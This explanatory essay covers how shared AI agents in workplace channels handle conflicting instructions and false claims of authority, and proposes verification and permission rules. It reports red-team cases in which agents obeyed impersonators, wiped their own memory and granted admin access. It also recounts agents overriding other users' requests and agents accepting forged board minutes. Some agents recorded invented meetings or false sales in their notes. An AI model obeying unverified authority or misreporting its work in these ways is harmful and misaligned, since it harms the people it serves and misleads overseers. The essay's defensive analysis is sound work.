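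Two other results suggest that models defer to authority. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that simulated lower-status agents were more likely to comply with unsafe requests from higher-status agents. In Kumar (2026), *Authority Bias in Language Models*, a note from a "verified source" endorsing a wrong answer overturned 45–88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. That test concerned facts, though, and a model may reasonably trust a source about facts without taking orders from it. In the closest test with several people, Yang and colleagues found that misleading job titles worsened the performance of one of four models.

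### Incidents and worries at work

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, including Voroshilov's firm and the company in Ma and colleagues' test. The agent that Qadri and colleagues studied in a real company kept tagging a vice president, but that doesn't show that it obeyed the vice president. The user who compared that agent to an intern described a difficulty but didn't report that a colleague had derailed a task. A documented case would need to include the conflicting messages, each person's authority at the time and what the agent then did.

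### An experiment that would separate the three

Suppose the agent is halfway through the customer report, and a written policy says that only Ana may cancel it. Ana writes "keep going with the report", and Ben tells the agent to drop it. An experiment could vary the order of the two messages, Ben's tone and his title together, while keeping everyone's real authority the same.

| | One version | Other version |
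|---|---|---|
| Order | Ben writes before Ana | Ben writes after Ana |
| Tone | "Drop the report." | "DROP THE REPORT!!!" |
| Title | Ben is a sales assistant | Ben is vice president of sales |

This gives eight combinations, and the agent should continue the report in all of them. The researchers would then repeat all eight with a policy that lets only Ben cancel the report, because otherwise an agent that never stops work would get a perfect score. They would also need to deliver the messages both separately and in one block of text, since this can change which instruction the agent follows. A version without any policy would show what the agent does by default, though asking would often be the best response there.

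The experiment wouldn't have to be large. Suppose Ben's grander title raised the error rate from 5% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 430 independent runs with each title. Because every run also has an order and a tone, the same 860 or so runs could detect effects of that size for title, order and tone. Testing whether these influences reinforce one another would take roughly four times as many runs. For example, capital letters might sway the agent only when the sender is a vice president.

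## What happens when someone claims authority they do not have?

In most of the experiments on seniority, people held the titles that the model saw. In a real channel, someone may claim authority they lack. Suppose Ben wants the agent to drop Ana's report. He could make any of three false claims:

- He could pose as someone else, for instance by changing his display name to "Chen" before he writes.
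- He could use his own name but claim a role he doesn't hold, such as being in charge of customer reports this month.
- He could claim to have someone else's approval, by writing "Ana says we can drop it".

Ben may sincerely believe he has the authority, because he misunderstood Ana in a meeting or thinks he took over the reports when a colleague left. In an ordinary team, such mistakes are probably more common than fraud, and they give the agent the same problem. Muses-Bench covers false claims of authorization only as a way to get confidential data, whereas Ben wants to change someone's work.

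### What a model can't learn from text

A model receives its instructions, the speakers' names and their messages as one stream of text. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues argue in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) that the model therefore can't reliably authenticate an instruction. The agent's setup may state who its owner is, but the model can't check for itself that the person now writing is that owner.

Slack's user ID would expose Ben if he posed as Chen, but it wouldn't expose the other two claims. If Ben writes "Ana says we can drop it" from his own account, the ID shows that he wrote the sentence but not whether Ana said that. It also doesn't show whether anyone put him in charge of customer reports.

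A model can still judge whether a claim is plausible. It might notice that Ana asked for the report an hour ago and seems unlikely to have changed her mind. This would catch some careless false claims, but the model could still accept a false claim that sounds plausible or reject a true one that is surprising.

### Agents that obeyed the wrong person

Shapira and colleagues tested how agents respond to such claims. They ran six agents on OpenClaw across two servers of the chat service Discord. Each agent could run commands on its own virtual machine, rewrite its own instructions, and use email. Four ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, who set it up and controlled it, and the researchers called everyone else a non-owner.

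Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. They wanted to show which failures were possible, and one example is enough for that. They didn't document every failed attempt or estimate how often the failures occur.

Non-owners could often get what they wanted without claiming any authority. The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, ran commands and transferred files for non-owners as long as the request didn't look harmful. After a non-owner said that time was running out, a Kimi agent called Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine unrelated emails.

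Another Kimi agent, Jarvis, had access to emails in which the researchers had planted private details. A non-owner mentioned Jarvis's owner by name, invented a shared project with a deadline and asked for recent emails. Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number but sent whole emails that contained the number and bank details. The non-owner got the emails without ever saying that the owner had approved the request.

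In the clearest case of false identity, a researcher changed his Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, in a channel where Ash had already refused his requests. Ash noticed that the user ID hadn't changed and refused again. The researcher then opened a private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of its earlier suspicion, and it accepted him as Chris based on the name and his tone. It followed his orders to wipe the files that held its memory and settings, change its own name and give him administrative access. The ID could have exposed him in the private channel too, but Ash didn't check it.

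Several researchers failed to convince Ash that they were the owner before one succeeded. Once the successful method was known, it worked again. After the two weeks, another researcher posed as Chris and reported an invented emergency, accusing a named man of planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its entire mailing list.

A separate test shows why the owner's identity was worth faking. A researcher spent a long time blaming Ash for a real breach of privacy, until it agreed to leave the server. When the real Chris, its owner, told it to stay, it immediately reversed that decision.

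One researcher gained lasting control of Ash without posing as anyone. He proposed writing a "constitution" for the Discord server together, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, which in effect made him the rule-maker, and he added new rules and a list of banned members. Ash then removed people from the server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. A shared agent's standing instructions carry a similar risk if anyone in the channel can edit them.

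### Agents that refused

Shapira and colleagues also report attempts that failed. One researcher sent an agent fake system commands and administrator tags, and claimed to have special testing privileges. The agent rejected more than 14 variations, explaining in one reply that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". An agent also refused to forge the sender's address on an email. Jarvis, which had given away the bank details, refused to alter them in the stored emails when the same person claimed they were wrong.

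In a more elaborate impersonation, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and warning that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents refused to believe him, but they checked his story by messaging Andy's Discord account to ask whether he was still Andy. An impostor who had taken over that account would have said yes too. The agents then took each other's agreement as confirmation, although both had relied on the same account.

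They were right to reject the email, but they would probably have rejected it even if it had been true. They also rejected the other proof of identity the researcher offered, so a real owner who had lost his accounts would have had no way to regain control.

The agents mostly refused requests that looked like attacks and accepted requests that looked like office work. This rough pattern comes from a few hand-picked cases on models that have since been surpassed. It still matters for Ana because a request to drop a report looks like office work, so an agent might not suspect a false claim behind it.

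### The vending machine and the forged board minutes

Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop, where it chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. In the first phase, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, staff talked it into numerous discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all its customers. After an employee questioned this, it announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Most of these customers simply asked, and Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree.

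False claims of approval played a larger part in the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's December 2025 report on that phase, *Project Vend*, describes a staff vote to name a second agent that would act as Claudius's chief executive. One employee claimed that their whole part of the organization had voted for "Big Dawg", a name that a colleague, Mihir, had suggested. Claudius believed this without evidence. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir himself was now the chief executive. The people running the project had to step in and give the job to the agent they had chosen, Seymour Cash.

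Claudius also claimed authority it didn't have. When someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that it had no power to employ anyone, and it withdrew the offer.

In late 2025, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists test both versions of the agent. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) reports that the first version was strict while only a few colleagues could write to it, but became less strict after nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, accused Claudius of breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius then set every price to zero.

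Seymour Cash supervised the second version, which for a while turned down requests for lower prices. Then a reporter, Katherine Long, posted forged minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board included colleagues in the channel and had suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour that the minutes looked fabricated. Seymour demanded that one of four named colleagues confirm the meeting, and told Claudius not to follow any orders based on the minutes until one of them did.

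This check was sensible, but after more discussion between the two agents, Seymour accepted the board's decision and everything was free again. The Journal mentions no confirmation from any of the four. The agents had spotted the forgery and knew how to test it, but nothing outside the model required them to carry out the test.

Anthropic and Andon Labs thought Claudius might have lost track of its goals because its context window had filled with messages. Anthropic also told the Journal that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. Adding a supervisor evidently didn't solve the problem. In Anthropic's offices, Seymour had approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots, which may also explain why Seymour gave in over the minutes.

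Anthropic had more success with procedures. Claudius had to check the cost and delivery time before it quoted a price, which made its offers more realistic. Anthropic didn't report a similar procedure for claims of authority.

By June 2026, Andon Labs had a newer agent, Vendo. About 25 journalists at Fortune tried to trick it before a conference. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that an editor forged a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and presented a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected it. This is encouraging, but Vendo may have objected to the goods rather than seen through the letter, since the journalists had also been asking for firearms and marijuana. A forged approval for something harmless would be a better test. Vendo still had trouble handling dozens of requests at once, and recorded some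 items as bought when they weren't.

### The doctor on the telephone

People also obey strangers who claim authority. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues studied 22 nurses on night duty. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how an unknown "Dr. Smith" telephoned each nurse and told her to give a patient 20 mg of a drug whose label set a maximum of 10 mg. Twenty-one of the 22 prepared to give the dose before the researchers stopped them. The nurses didn't know the drug was harmless.

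About half of those who obeyed had noticed that the dose was too high, and the others hadn't checked. So a written limit failed in two ways, and an agent could fail in either. It might never look up who owns the report, or it might look it up and still give in, as Claudius and Seymour did over the minutes.

Hofling's team also described the situation to other nurses, most of whom predicted they would refuse. JoVE's *Obedience* uses the contrast to show that people may act against their better judgment in the actual situation. For the same reason, a team that wants to know how its agent handles false claims of authority should test it with some, not just ask it what it would do.

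A 1977 follow-up by Rank and Jacobson had a very different result. Only two of 18 nurses prepared the medicine, and the other 16 all tried to check the order, according to Spiegeloog, a Dutch psychology magazine. These nurses knew the drug and could talk to colleagues. The study changed both conditions at once, so it doesn't show which mattered more, but it suggests that obedience depends heavily on whether people have the means to check. An agent in Ana's channel can ask colleagues, but as Doug and Mira showed, it has to choose someone whose answer is independent of the claim.

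### Fraud by fake executives

Criminals exploit the same weakness in companies through "CEO fraud", in which someone poses as a senior executive and persuades an employee to make an urgent payment. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* gives figures from British banks.

| Year | Cases of CEO fraud | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 461 | £12.7 million |
| 2022 | 432 | £13.4 million |
| 2023 | 411 | £11.6 million |
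| 2024 | 277 | £11.9 million |
| 2025 | 197 | £5.6 million |

CEO fraud was the rarest of the eight scams in these statistics in 2025, but it had the highest average loss, just over £28,000, and victims got back only 20% of the money. The figures cover only successful frauds, so they don't show how many employees refused a fake executive's request.

The American figures are much larger but cover more kinds of fraud. Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report* gives 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.046 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. In 2024 there were 21,442 complaints and $2.77 billion in losses. The category also includes fraud by criminals who pose as suppliers and send new bank details. UK Finance counts that scam separately in Britain and recorded 1,217 cases on business accounts in 2025, compared with 171 cases of CEO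 fraud. If the American mix is similar, fake executives account for only a small part of the $3 billion.

The supplier scam is a useful warning for teams with shared agents because the criminal doesn't need to pose as someone senior. The message is about a bill the company expects to pay, and only the account number is wrong. Ben's claim that Ana wants the lost accounts left out of her report would seem just as ordinary.

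### Checking who sent the message

A team has three main ways to check such claims. The table shows what each one does when it works as intended.

| Check | Posing as someone else | Claiming a false role | Claiming someone's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity verified by the platform | Stops it, unless the impostor has taken over the real account | Stops it only if a register links each account to a role | Doesn't stop it |
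| Confirmation through a second channel | Stops it if the real person answers there | Stops it if the agent asks whoever assigns the role | Stops it if the agent asks the supposed approver |
| Approval record | Stops it unless the impostor can approve from the real account | Stops it if only people in the right role can approve | Stops it if only the approver can create the record |

Platform-verified identity takes the least work of the three, because Slack and Discord already attach a user ID to every message. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent ID to the agent's instructions, so that the agent can recognize the owner in every channel. This would probably have protected Ash from the person posing as Chris. But Ash could rewrite its own instructions, so an impostor who got past the check once could have had Ash replace the owner's ID with his own. The list of IDs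 should be stored where neither the agent nor ordinary channel members can change it.

The software should also take the sender's ID from the message itself instead of letting the model state who is asking. In Lin and colleagues' test, the restaurant agent could state this itself.

An ID only identifies an account, and someone else may be using that account. UK Finance notes that criminals who commit CEO fraud either fake the sender's address or break into the company's email system. Verifying the account would expose a faked address but not a break-in. Each ID also applies to only one platform. If Ana uses Slack on Monday and email on Wednesday, the agent can recognize her as the same person only if someone has told it that both accounts are hers.

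### Asking through a second channel

If Ben writes "Ana says we can drop it", the agent can check by sending Ana a direct message. Checking through a second channel works against all three claims, but only if that channel is independent of the first. Messaging Ana on Slack is a good way to check what Ben says about her, but not a good way to find out whether someone has taken over her Slack account. The agent should also find the contact details itself, because Ben may control who answers a number he supplies for "Chen's new phone".

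A telephone call is less reliable as proof of identity than it used to be. According to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026), the FBI warns that criminals can use AI to write emails in a chief executive's style and clone voices to request payments. Calling a number already on file still helps, because the criminal would have to intercept the call as well as imitate the voice.

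When the agent asks for confirmation, it must also name the action. If it asks Ana, "Is Ben's change all right?", she may agree without realizing that he wants to cancel the whole report. She is less likely to misunderstand "Ben has asked me to cancel Friday's customer report. Do you want me to?" The agent must then wait for her answer. Seymour asked for confirmation and went ahead without it, so the software that carries out the action should enforce the check when a mistake would be serious.

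### Keeping a record of approval

An approval record is an entry that the approver makes from their own account, stating which action they allow. Ana might cancel the report by pressing a button in the tracker, and the software would store her ID, the task and the time. The agent could then look for that entry and ignore what Ben says about her approval. Long's forged minutes would have had no effect if Seymour's authority had depended on such a record.

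An agent can't rely on its own notes to confirm who has authority. During the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and its notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. An agent also can't rely on a document that anyone may edit, as Ash's constitution showed.

A record should also cover a specific action and expire. If Ana approves leaving out the lost accounts this week, an entry that reads only "Ana approved Ben's changes" could let Ben alter her next report too.

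These checks don't help if someone deceives the person who has the authority. In CEO fraud, the employee who makes the payment is often entitled to make it, so the company's records may look in order. Ben could likewise falsely tell Ana that the customer no longer wants the report. She would then cancel it from her own account, with full authority, and the agent would be right to obey her. The agent could help only if it had access to the customer's messages and checked Ben's claim against them.

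Stricter checks also block people whose claims are true. Ana may lose her phone on the day she needs to stop an export, and an agent that refused her as Doug and Mira did would keep the export running. A team can name a second person in advance who can confirm her identity, and let anyone pause the export while the agent checks.

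## How can assignment authority be written as rules and enforced?

Once an agent's software knows that Ben sent a message, it can look up what Ben may do. Most large organizations already control access to files and systems this way, through role-based access control. An administrator gives each person one or more roles, such as "analyst", and gives each role a set of permissions. A person may do anything that at least one of their roles permits. NIST's *Role Based Access Control* dates the formal model to work by David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn in 1992, and the model became an American national standard in 2004. Role-based access control spread because it makes administration cheaper. When Ana changes teams, an administrator changes her role instead of hundreds of separate permissions.

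The check gives a yes or no for one person and one act. If Ana and Ben may both change the customer report, it passes both and doesn't settle whose change stands. Some versions rank the roles, but a senior role only inherits the permissions of the roles below it, and its holder's instructions don't override anyone's. Roles also tend to apply across a whole system, while Ana's authority comes from her connection to one report. Some products for handling emergencies separate the authority to direct work from access permissions. Datadog's *responder types* explains that roles such as incident commander are unrelated to the company's role-based access control.

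*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the confused deputy problem can also arise between agents. If Ben's personal assistant couldn't run an export and asked the team's agent to do it, a check of only the team agent's permissions would pass. The request therefore has to carry Ben's identity.

### Who may do what to a task

The table below shows one possible set of rules for a team's agent. The queue manager decides the order of the agent's work, and the incident lead takes charge during an emergency. "Team member" means a colleague dealing with someone else's task, so for his own demo Ben is the task owner rather than a team member.

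| Act | Task owner | Queue manager | Team member | Incident lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign new work | Yes | Yes | Yes, and becomes its owner | Yes, for the incident |
| Add a constraint | Yes | No | Can suggest one to the owner | Yes, for the incident |
| Reprioritize | Among their own tasks | Yes | No | Yes, for the incident |
| Pause | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a reason | Yes |
| Cancel | Yes | No | No | No |
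| Resume | Yes, except after an incident pause | After their own pause | After their own pause | Yes, after an incident pause |

OASIS, a standards body, published a much longer table of this kind for tasks that software hands to people. In it, "skip" makes a task obsolete, while "stop" only returns it to the person who had reserved it. A chat message such as "stop the report" could easily mean either cancel or pause, so an agent has to decide which is meant. Pausing is the safer guess because someone can reverse it.

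Under the OASIS table, the person who started a task, its stakeholders and its administrators may skip it. The table leaves many other cases to each vendor, including whether people who are only eligible to do the task may skip it. Red Hat's *BPMN2 task permission matrix in process designer* lets them. Under the same rule, Ben could cancel Ana's report just because he was eligible to write it.

While the standard was being written, there was an argument about who should be able to change a task's priority. Alireza, a contributor to its mailing list, wanted only stakeholders and administrators to do so. He argued that otherwise people would set priorities to suit their own queues and might give the same task different priorities. OASIS left this to vendors as well. His argument seems right for a shared agent, because everyone's tasks are in the same queue.

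The incident lead's powers follow a practice from software operations. PagerDuty's *Incident Commander* gives one person the highest rank on an emergency call, whatever their usual rank, and even an intern can qualify. In the table, the incident lead can delay Ana's report until the incident ends but can't cancel it, because whether anyone still wants the report is a separate question.

A task may also need more than one decision. *AZOWL AgentOps* treats delivering a report as a separate assignment, which may require a decision about the exact report and its destination. Under such a rule, Ana's request for a report wouldn't let the agent send it to a customer.

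### From a message to a decision

A table of roles is useful only if the software can connect an ordinary message to one of its cells. A procedure for that could run as follows:

1. Verify the sender from the platform's user ID, with further checks if the message claims someone else's approval.
2. Classify the act, splitting the message if it contains several.
3. Find the task concerned and its owner.
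4. Check whether the sender's role permits the act on that task.
5. Look for a clash with other instructions that still apply.
6. Apply the precedence rule.
7. Act, pause the affected part, or refer the clash to people.
8. Tell anyone whose work has changed what happened, who asked for it and how to object.

Ordinary code can check the role and apply the precedence rule. Classifying the act, finding the task and noticing a clash usually require a language model, because people write instructions in everyday language. Laddha and colleagues found that the position and packaging of two instructions can affect which one a model follows, so keeping precedence in code has a clear advantage.

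Suppose the team's precedence rule is that the task owner decides whether a task goes ahead, and whoever controls a tool decides whether the agent may use it. Chen controls the export tool. The procedure then handles Wednesday's messages like this:

| | Ben: "drop the report" | Ben: "prepare a demo" | Chen: "stop all data exports" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Cancel | Assign | Pause a tool |
| Task and owner | The report, Ana | A new task, Ben | Every task that needs an export |
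| Role check | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Clash | Ana still wants the report | None, if the agent has time for both | Ana's report needs an export on Thursday |
| Result | The report continues | The demo joins the queue | The agent holds the export and continues the rest of the report |
| Notice | Ben learns that only Ana can cancel; Ana learns that he asked | Ben gets an expected finish time | Ana learns of the hold; Chen learns that it affects her report |

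On Thursday, Ana writes "please carry on with the report". The software finds that the report is already in progress and that Chen has paused one tool it needs, so Ana's message doesn't release the export.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, distinguishes "all-of" actions, which need the current authority of every relevant principal, from "any-of" actions, which need only one principal's. The export should be all-of, because Ana has to want it and Chen has to allow it. *SARC* calls it unsafe for a system to default to any-of without telling anyone. With that default, Ana's request alone would be enough to send the data.

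The software should check for clashes again just before any step it can't undo. In *Worse Together* (2026), each user in a group of 4, 8 or 16 had their own agent, and the agents jointly filled a food cart or split the cost of lodging. An agent overrode another user's request, for example by removing an item that person wanted, in 65% to 77% of team episodes, depending on the model. An agent could also check out before a colleague's message had reached it. Blocking checkout on the server until the agent had read every waiting message recovered 73.1% of Claude Opus 5's failed cases. Those users didn't share one agent, but the same safeguard could make a shared agent read Chen's order before it starts an export.

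### Many may pause, few may cancel or resume

American offshore oil rigs have a rule similar to the pause row in the table. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, operators must let all personnel stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Anyone who receives a stop-work order must comply immediately. Work can resume only when the one person with "ultimate work authority" determines that the danger has passed, and someone must record that decision in writing. Everyone must also know at all times who that person is.

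The rule suits cases where a mistaken restart could do much more harm than a mistaken stop. Claude Tag implements only half of it, since anyone in a channel can restart the agent after a colleague has stopped it. Slurm, which schedules jobs on shared computers, comes closer. According to SchedMD's manual for the *scontrol* command, the owner of a waiting job can release a hold they placed themselves but not one that a privileged user placed. Software could apply the same distinction to Ana and Chen.

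In Slurm, holding a job that has already started doesn't stop it. The hold takes effect only if the job returns to the queue. A pause on Ana's report would have to stop work already in progress, including work by any helper agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of "orphaned instances", which keep running after someone has shut down the agent that supervised them.

The obvious way to abuse a pause is to use it to cancel the work. Ben could pause the report on Wednesday and leave it paused until after Friday. The offshore rule limits such abuse by defining imminent danger as a risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. A team could likewise accept only certain reasons for a pause, such as a wrong recipient, exposed private data or an error in the figures. Ben could still give a false reason, but Ana would see his name beside it and could resume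 the work.

An expiry time on a pause would help if Ana is away. The OASIS standard includes a version of "suspend" that lasts for a set period or until a set time, and a team might let a colleague's pause lapse after two hours. A pause for a suspected data leak should last until whoever controls the data lifts it, because otherwise the export would restart if nobody answered.

Honest mistakes also add up when many people can pause a job. If each of ten colleagues independently has a 2% chance of wrongly pausing a given job, the chance of at least one wrongful pause is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Punishing false alarms could reduce this, but it would also make people hesitate to raise real ones, which is presumably why the offshore rule forbids reprisals. Requiring the queue manager to agree to a second pause for the same reason would do less damage.

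### How Harness-MU divides the work

Fan and colleagues built and tested a system along these lines in June 2026. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it reads, which tools it can call and what happens to its output. Their argument is that a prompt can only make a model likely to respect permissions and authority, whereas code can enforce them. The prompts that Yang and colleagues tested, with mixed results, rely on the model in this way. Harness-MU has four modules:

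- **Gatekeeper.** Before any model runs, this code looks up each person's authority level and the protected items they may see. Nothing in the conversation can change either.
- **Mediator.** This module writes a plan for each person. It can tell the next module to follow the request, follow part of it or defer it, or to share a protected item or politely refuse.
- **Workers.** A separate model call writes each person's reply. It receives that person's request, the shared information and the relevant part of the plan, but nobody else's messages.
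- **ComplianceChecker.** This code inspects every reply. If it finds a protected item that the person may not see, it substitutes a fixed refusal. If a reply breaks a checkable condition, such as a word limit, it sends the failure back for another attempt.

The Mediator is itself a language model, so code and model are less cleanly divided than the argument suggests. Under its prompt, it may not change anyone's authority level and must always let the highest level prevail. But it still judges whether a lower-ranked person's request conflicts with a higher-ranked person's.

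Fan and colleagues used two tests from Muses-Bench, one on carrying out instructions and one on protecting data. For comparison, they also ran the same models without the harness, using the ordinary prompt from Yang and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of checkable conditions each model met in the instruction test.

| Model | Compatible requests, without and with Harness-MU | Conflicting requests, without and with Harness-MU |
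|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.2, then 98.2 | 87.0, then 97.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 91.4, then 98.1 | 85.1, then 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.4, then 96.1 | 58.1, then 92.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 42.2, then 91.2 | 30.9, then 78.1 |

The weakest model, GPT-4.1 nano, improved the most, by 48.9 percentage points, on requests that didn't conflict, so settling disputes can't explain the gain. The model apparently struggled to answer several people in one reply and did far better when it wrote to each separately. The strongest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gained 5 points on compatible requests and 10 on conflicting ones. These gains better indicate what a team using a good model might expect.

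The researchers also scored the replies before the ComplianceChecker corrected them. GPT-4.1 nano's uncorrected replies scored 83.2 on compatible requests, so about 41 of the 48.9 points it gained came from the Mediator and the Workers, and 8 from the corrections. They didn't test the Mediator and the Workers separately, so most of the benefit may come from giving each person a separate model call, and little from the plan.

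Even the 8 points probably overstate what corrections would add in a team. The ComplianceChecker uses the same programs that score the benchmark, so a model can retry after failing the checks it will be scored on. Fan and colleagues fairly point out that the programs check only the stated conditions and reveal no model answers, but nobody has a program that can check whether Ben's demo suits his prospect.

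With the harness, all four models scored 100 for privacy on protected data, compared with 92.6 to 100 without it. Authorized people also got what they asked for more often. The rate rose from 59.7% to 98.9% with DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 25.7% to 58.9% with GPT-4.1 nano, which still refused many people who were entitled to an answer.

The privacy score is perfect because the harness and the benchmark define a leak in the same way, as a reply that contains the protected text, ignoring capitals. The harness replaces every such reply, so the benchmark can't find any. If the protected text is "$91,400" and a Worker writes "a little over ninety-one thousand dollars", both would miss it. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that disguised wording could get past the filter, and suggest tracking where information flows as a stronger defense. The filter still improved DeepSeek V4 Pro's privacy score, which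 would have been 93.2 without it.

On the data test, the harness used roughly 152,000 tokens (word fragments) per case, compared with 30,000 for the ordinary setup, and made about 51 model calls instead of six. It still finished 11% sooner, in 131 seconds, because the Workers ran in parallel on shorter inputs.

Ana's team would have trouble meeting some of the system's assumptions. Someone has to declare every person's authority and list every protected item before the conversation starts. The authority levels form a single ranking, and the harness must satisfy the core goals of everyone at the top. If Ana and Ben shared the top level and had conflicting core goals, no action would satisfy the formula. The tests also involved no tools, so they didn't cover a half-finished export.

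Isolating the Workers also has drawbacks. It prevents Ben from slipping instructions into Ana's conversation, but it would hide his useful news that the customer has left. The Workers' prompt also forbids them to mention other users, so a person whose request the harness defers learns that higher-priority users came first, but not whom to talk to about it.

### Rank, ownership or subject area

Harness-MU gives precedence by rank, which is the easiest basis to program because companies already have organization charts. It also converts authority levels into weights for dividing the agent's effort, and Fan and colleagues allow the weights to be proportional to either the level or its square. Suppose Chen is at level 8 and Ana and Ben are at level 4. With plain levels, Chen gets 8 ÷ (8 + 4 + 4), or 50% of the weight, and Ana and Ben get 25% each. With squares, Chen gets 64 ÷ (64 + 16 + 16),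 or 67%, and Ana and Ben get 17% each. A programmer who chose squares over plain levels would shift a third of Ana's weight to Chen, and could do so without anyone in the department discussing it.

A fixed ranking could also make existing inequality worse, as Yang and colleagues warn. Junior employees would lose whenever the agent had to choose, however good their reasons. Their work would finish later, and if managers judged them by their output, they would look less productive and find it harder to be promoted. Where some groups hold few senior posts, their members' work would be delayed more often. Seniority matters among people as well, but a vice president who wants an assistant for the afternoon usually has to ask, which gives others a chance to object. An agent that applies the ranking automatically removes that chance.

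Task ownership protects Ana's tasks from Ben's instructions, and it adds little work if the team's tracker already names someone for each task. It can still be unfair because senior people may get the most important tasks in the first place, and anyone can claim the agent's time by filing requests early. An owner on leave can block a task that everyone else has given up on, so each task needs a deputy. Owning a task also doesn't entitle Ana to make decisions about company data.

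Dividing authority by subject handles that better. Chen decides about exports and Ana decides about the report, whatever their ranks. This approach is weakest where subjects overlap. If Chen wants former customers left out of all reports, that could be a rule about data, which Chen controls, or a change to the contents of Ana's report. Someone has to define where each subject ends, and new kinds of work will keep raising cases that the definitions don't settle.

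A sensible combination would use ownership to decide whether a task goes ahead, subject area to decide which tools and data it uses, and rank only to decide who writes the rules and hears objections. Emergencies are the main exception, since they need one person who can decide quickly. According to PagerDuty's *Subject Matter Expert*, seniority counts in normal times, but the incident commander outranks even the chief executive on an incident call. If an executive starts giving orders during the call, the commander asks, "Do you wish to take command?", and the executive must either accept the job openly or stop interrupting. An agent could ask Chen the same question if Chen's orders contradicted an incident lead's.

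Another possible basis is social choice theory, which studies how groups combine their members' preferences. Chen and colleagues' review of single-user assistants mentions proposals to draw on it. Voting might work for the format of a weekly summary, but it would let five colleagues cancel Ana's report.

### Do these two instructions conflict?

All these rules apply only after something has detected a conflict, and code can't generally tell whether two sentences conflict. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can detect conflicts. They wrote 100 detailed instructions for tasks such as emails and plans, added contradictory requirements, and asked 18 models whether each version contained a conflict. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an average F1 score of 91.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3%.

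Those contradictions were unusually clear because human annotators revised any that were open to argument, such as "150–200 words" against "brief". Conflicts between different kinds of requirement were also harder to spot (Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 74.6%) than conflicts within one kind (92.7%). Newer models would surely do better, but an order about exports and a request for a report differ more than any pair of requirements in the test.

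A model may also notice a conflict when asked but not mention it unprompted. When He and colleagues gave the models the contradictory instructions to carry out, Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the conflict in only 45% of cases. In cases with one or two conflicts, GPT-4o went ahead without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. This is a good reason to check for conflicts in a separate step, in which the software asks the model directly and acts on the answer.

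The model's errors also add up across the steps. If it classifies the act, finds the right task and judges clashes correctly each 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right in about 86% of cases. The agent would therefore mishandle about one message in seven even if the code had no bugs. "Pause" and "cancel" buttons on each task would remove two of the three guesses, because pressing a button identifies both the act and the task.

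Code can also do part of the clash check if each task lists the tools it needs. As soon as Chen blocks the export tool, the software could find every task that depends on it without interpreting any text, though it still couldn't determine whether Chen had meant "all" literally.

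## Should the agent settle a clash itself or refer it to people?

Written rules settle some clashes in advance. If only the task owner may cancel a report, the agent can't drop Ana's report at Ben's request, even if it agrees with him. But suppose the agent's weekly budget is enough for Ana's report or Ben's demo but not both, the two colleagues have equal rank, and nobody manages the queue. Both requests are valid, and the agent could respond in six ways.

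| Response | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a known rule | Under "first come, first served", Ana gets her report | Someone must have adopted the rule beforehand |
| Find a plan that satisfies both | The agent writes a shorter report and adapts last month's demo | Ana or Ben may need the full version |
| Choose | The agent decides that the report matters more | Ben may never learn that there was a choice |
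| Ask the requesters | Ana and Ben agree that the demo can wait until Monday | They may not answer, or may not agree |
| Refer upward | Chen decides | Chen may know little about either task |
| Wait | The agent does neither until someone settles the matter | Both may miss their deadlines |

The agent arbitrates when it chooses between the requests itself, and it refers the clash when it asks the requesters or goes to Chen. When it applies a rule, it carries out a decision people made when they adopted that rule, though this can look like arbitration because the agent acts without asking. The agent should usually look first for a plan that satisfies both Ana and Ben. It should still tell them what each would give up, since it could be wrong about what satisfies them.

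### Speed against legitimacy

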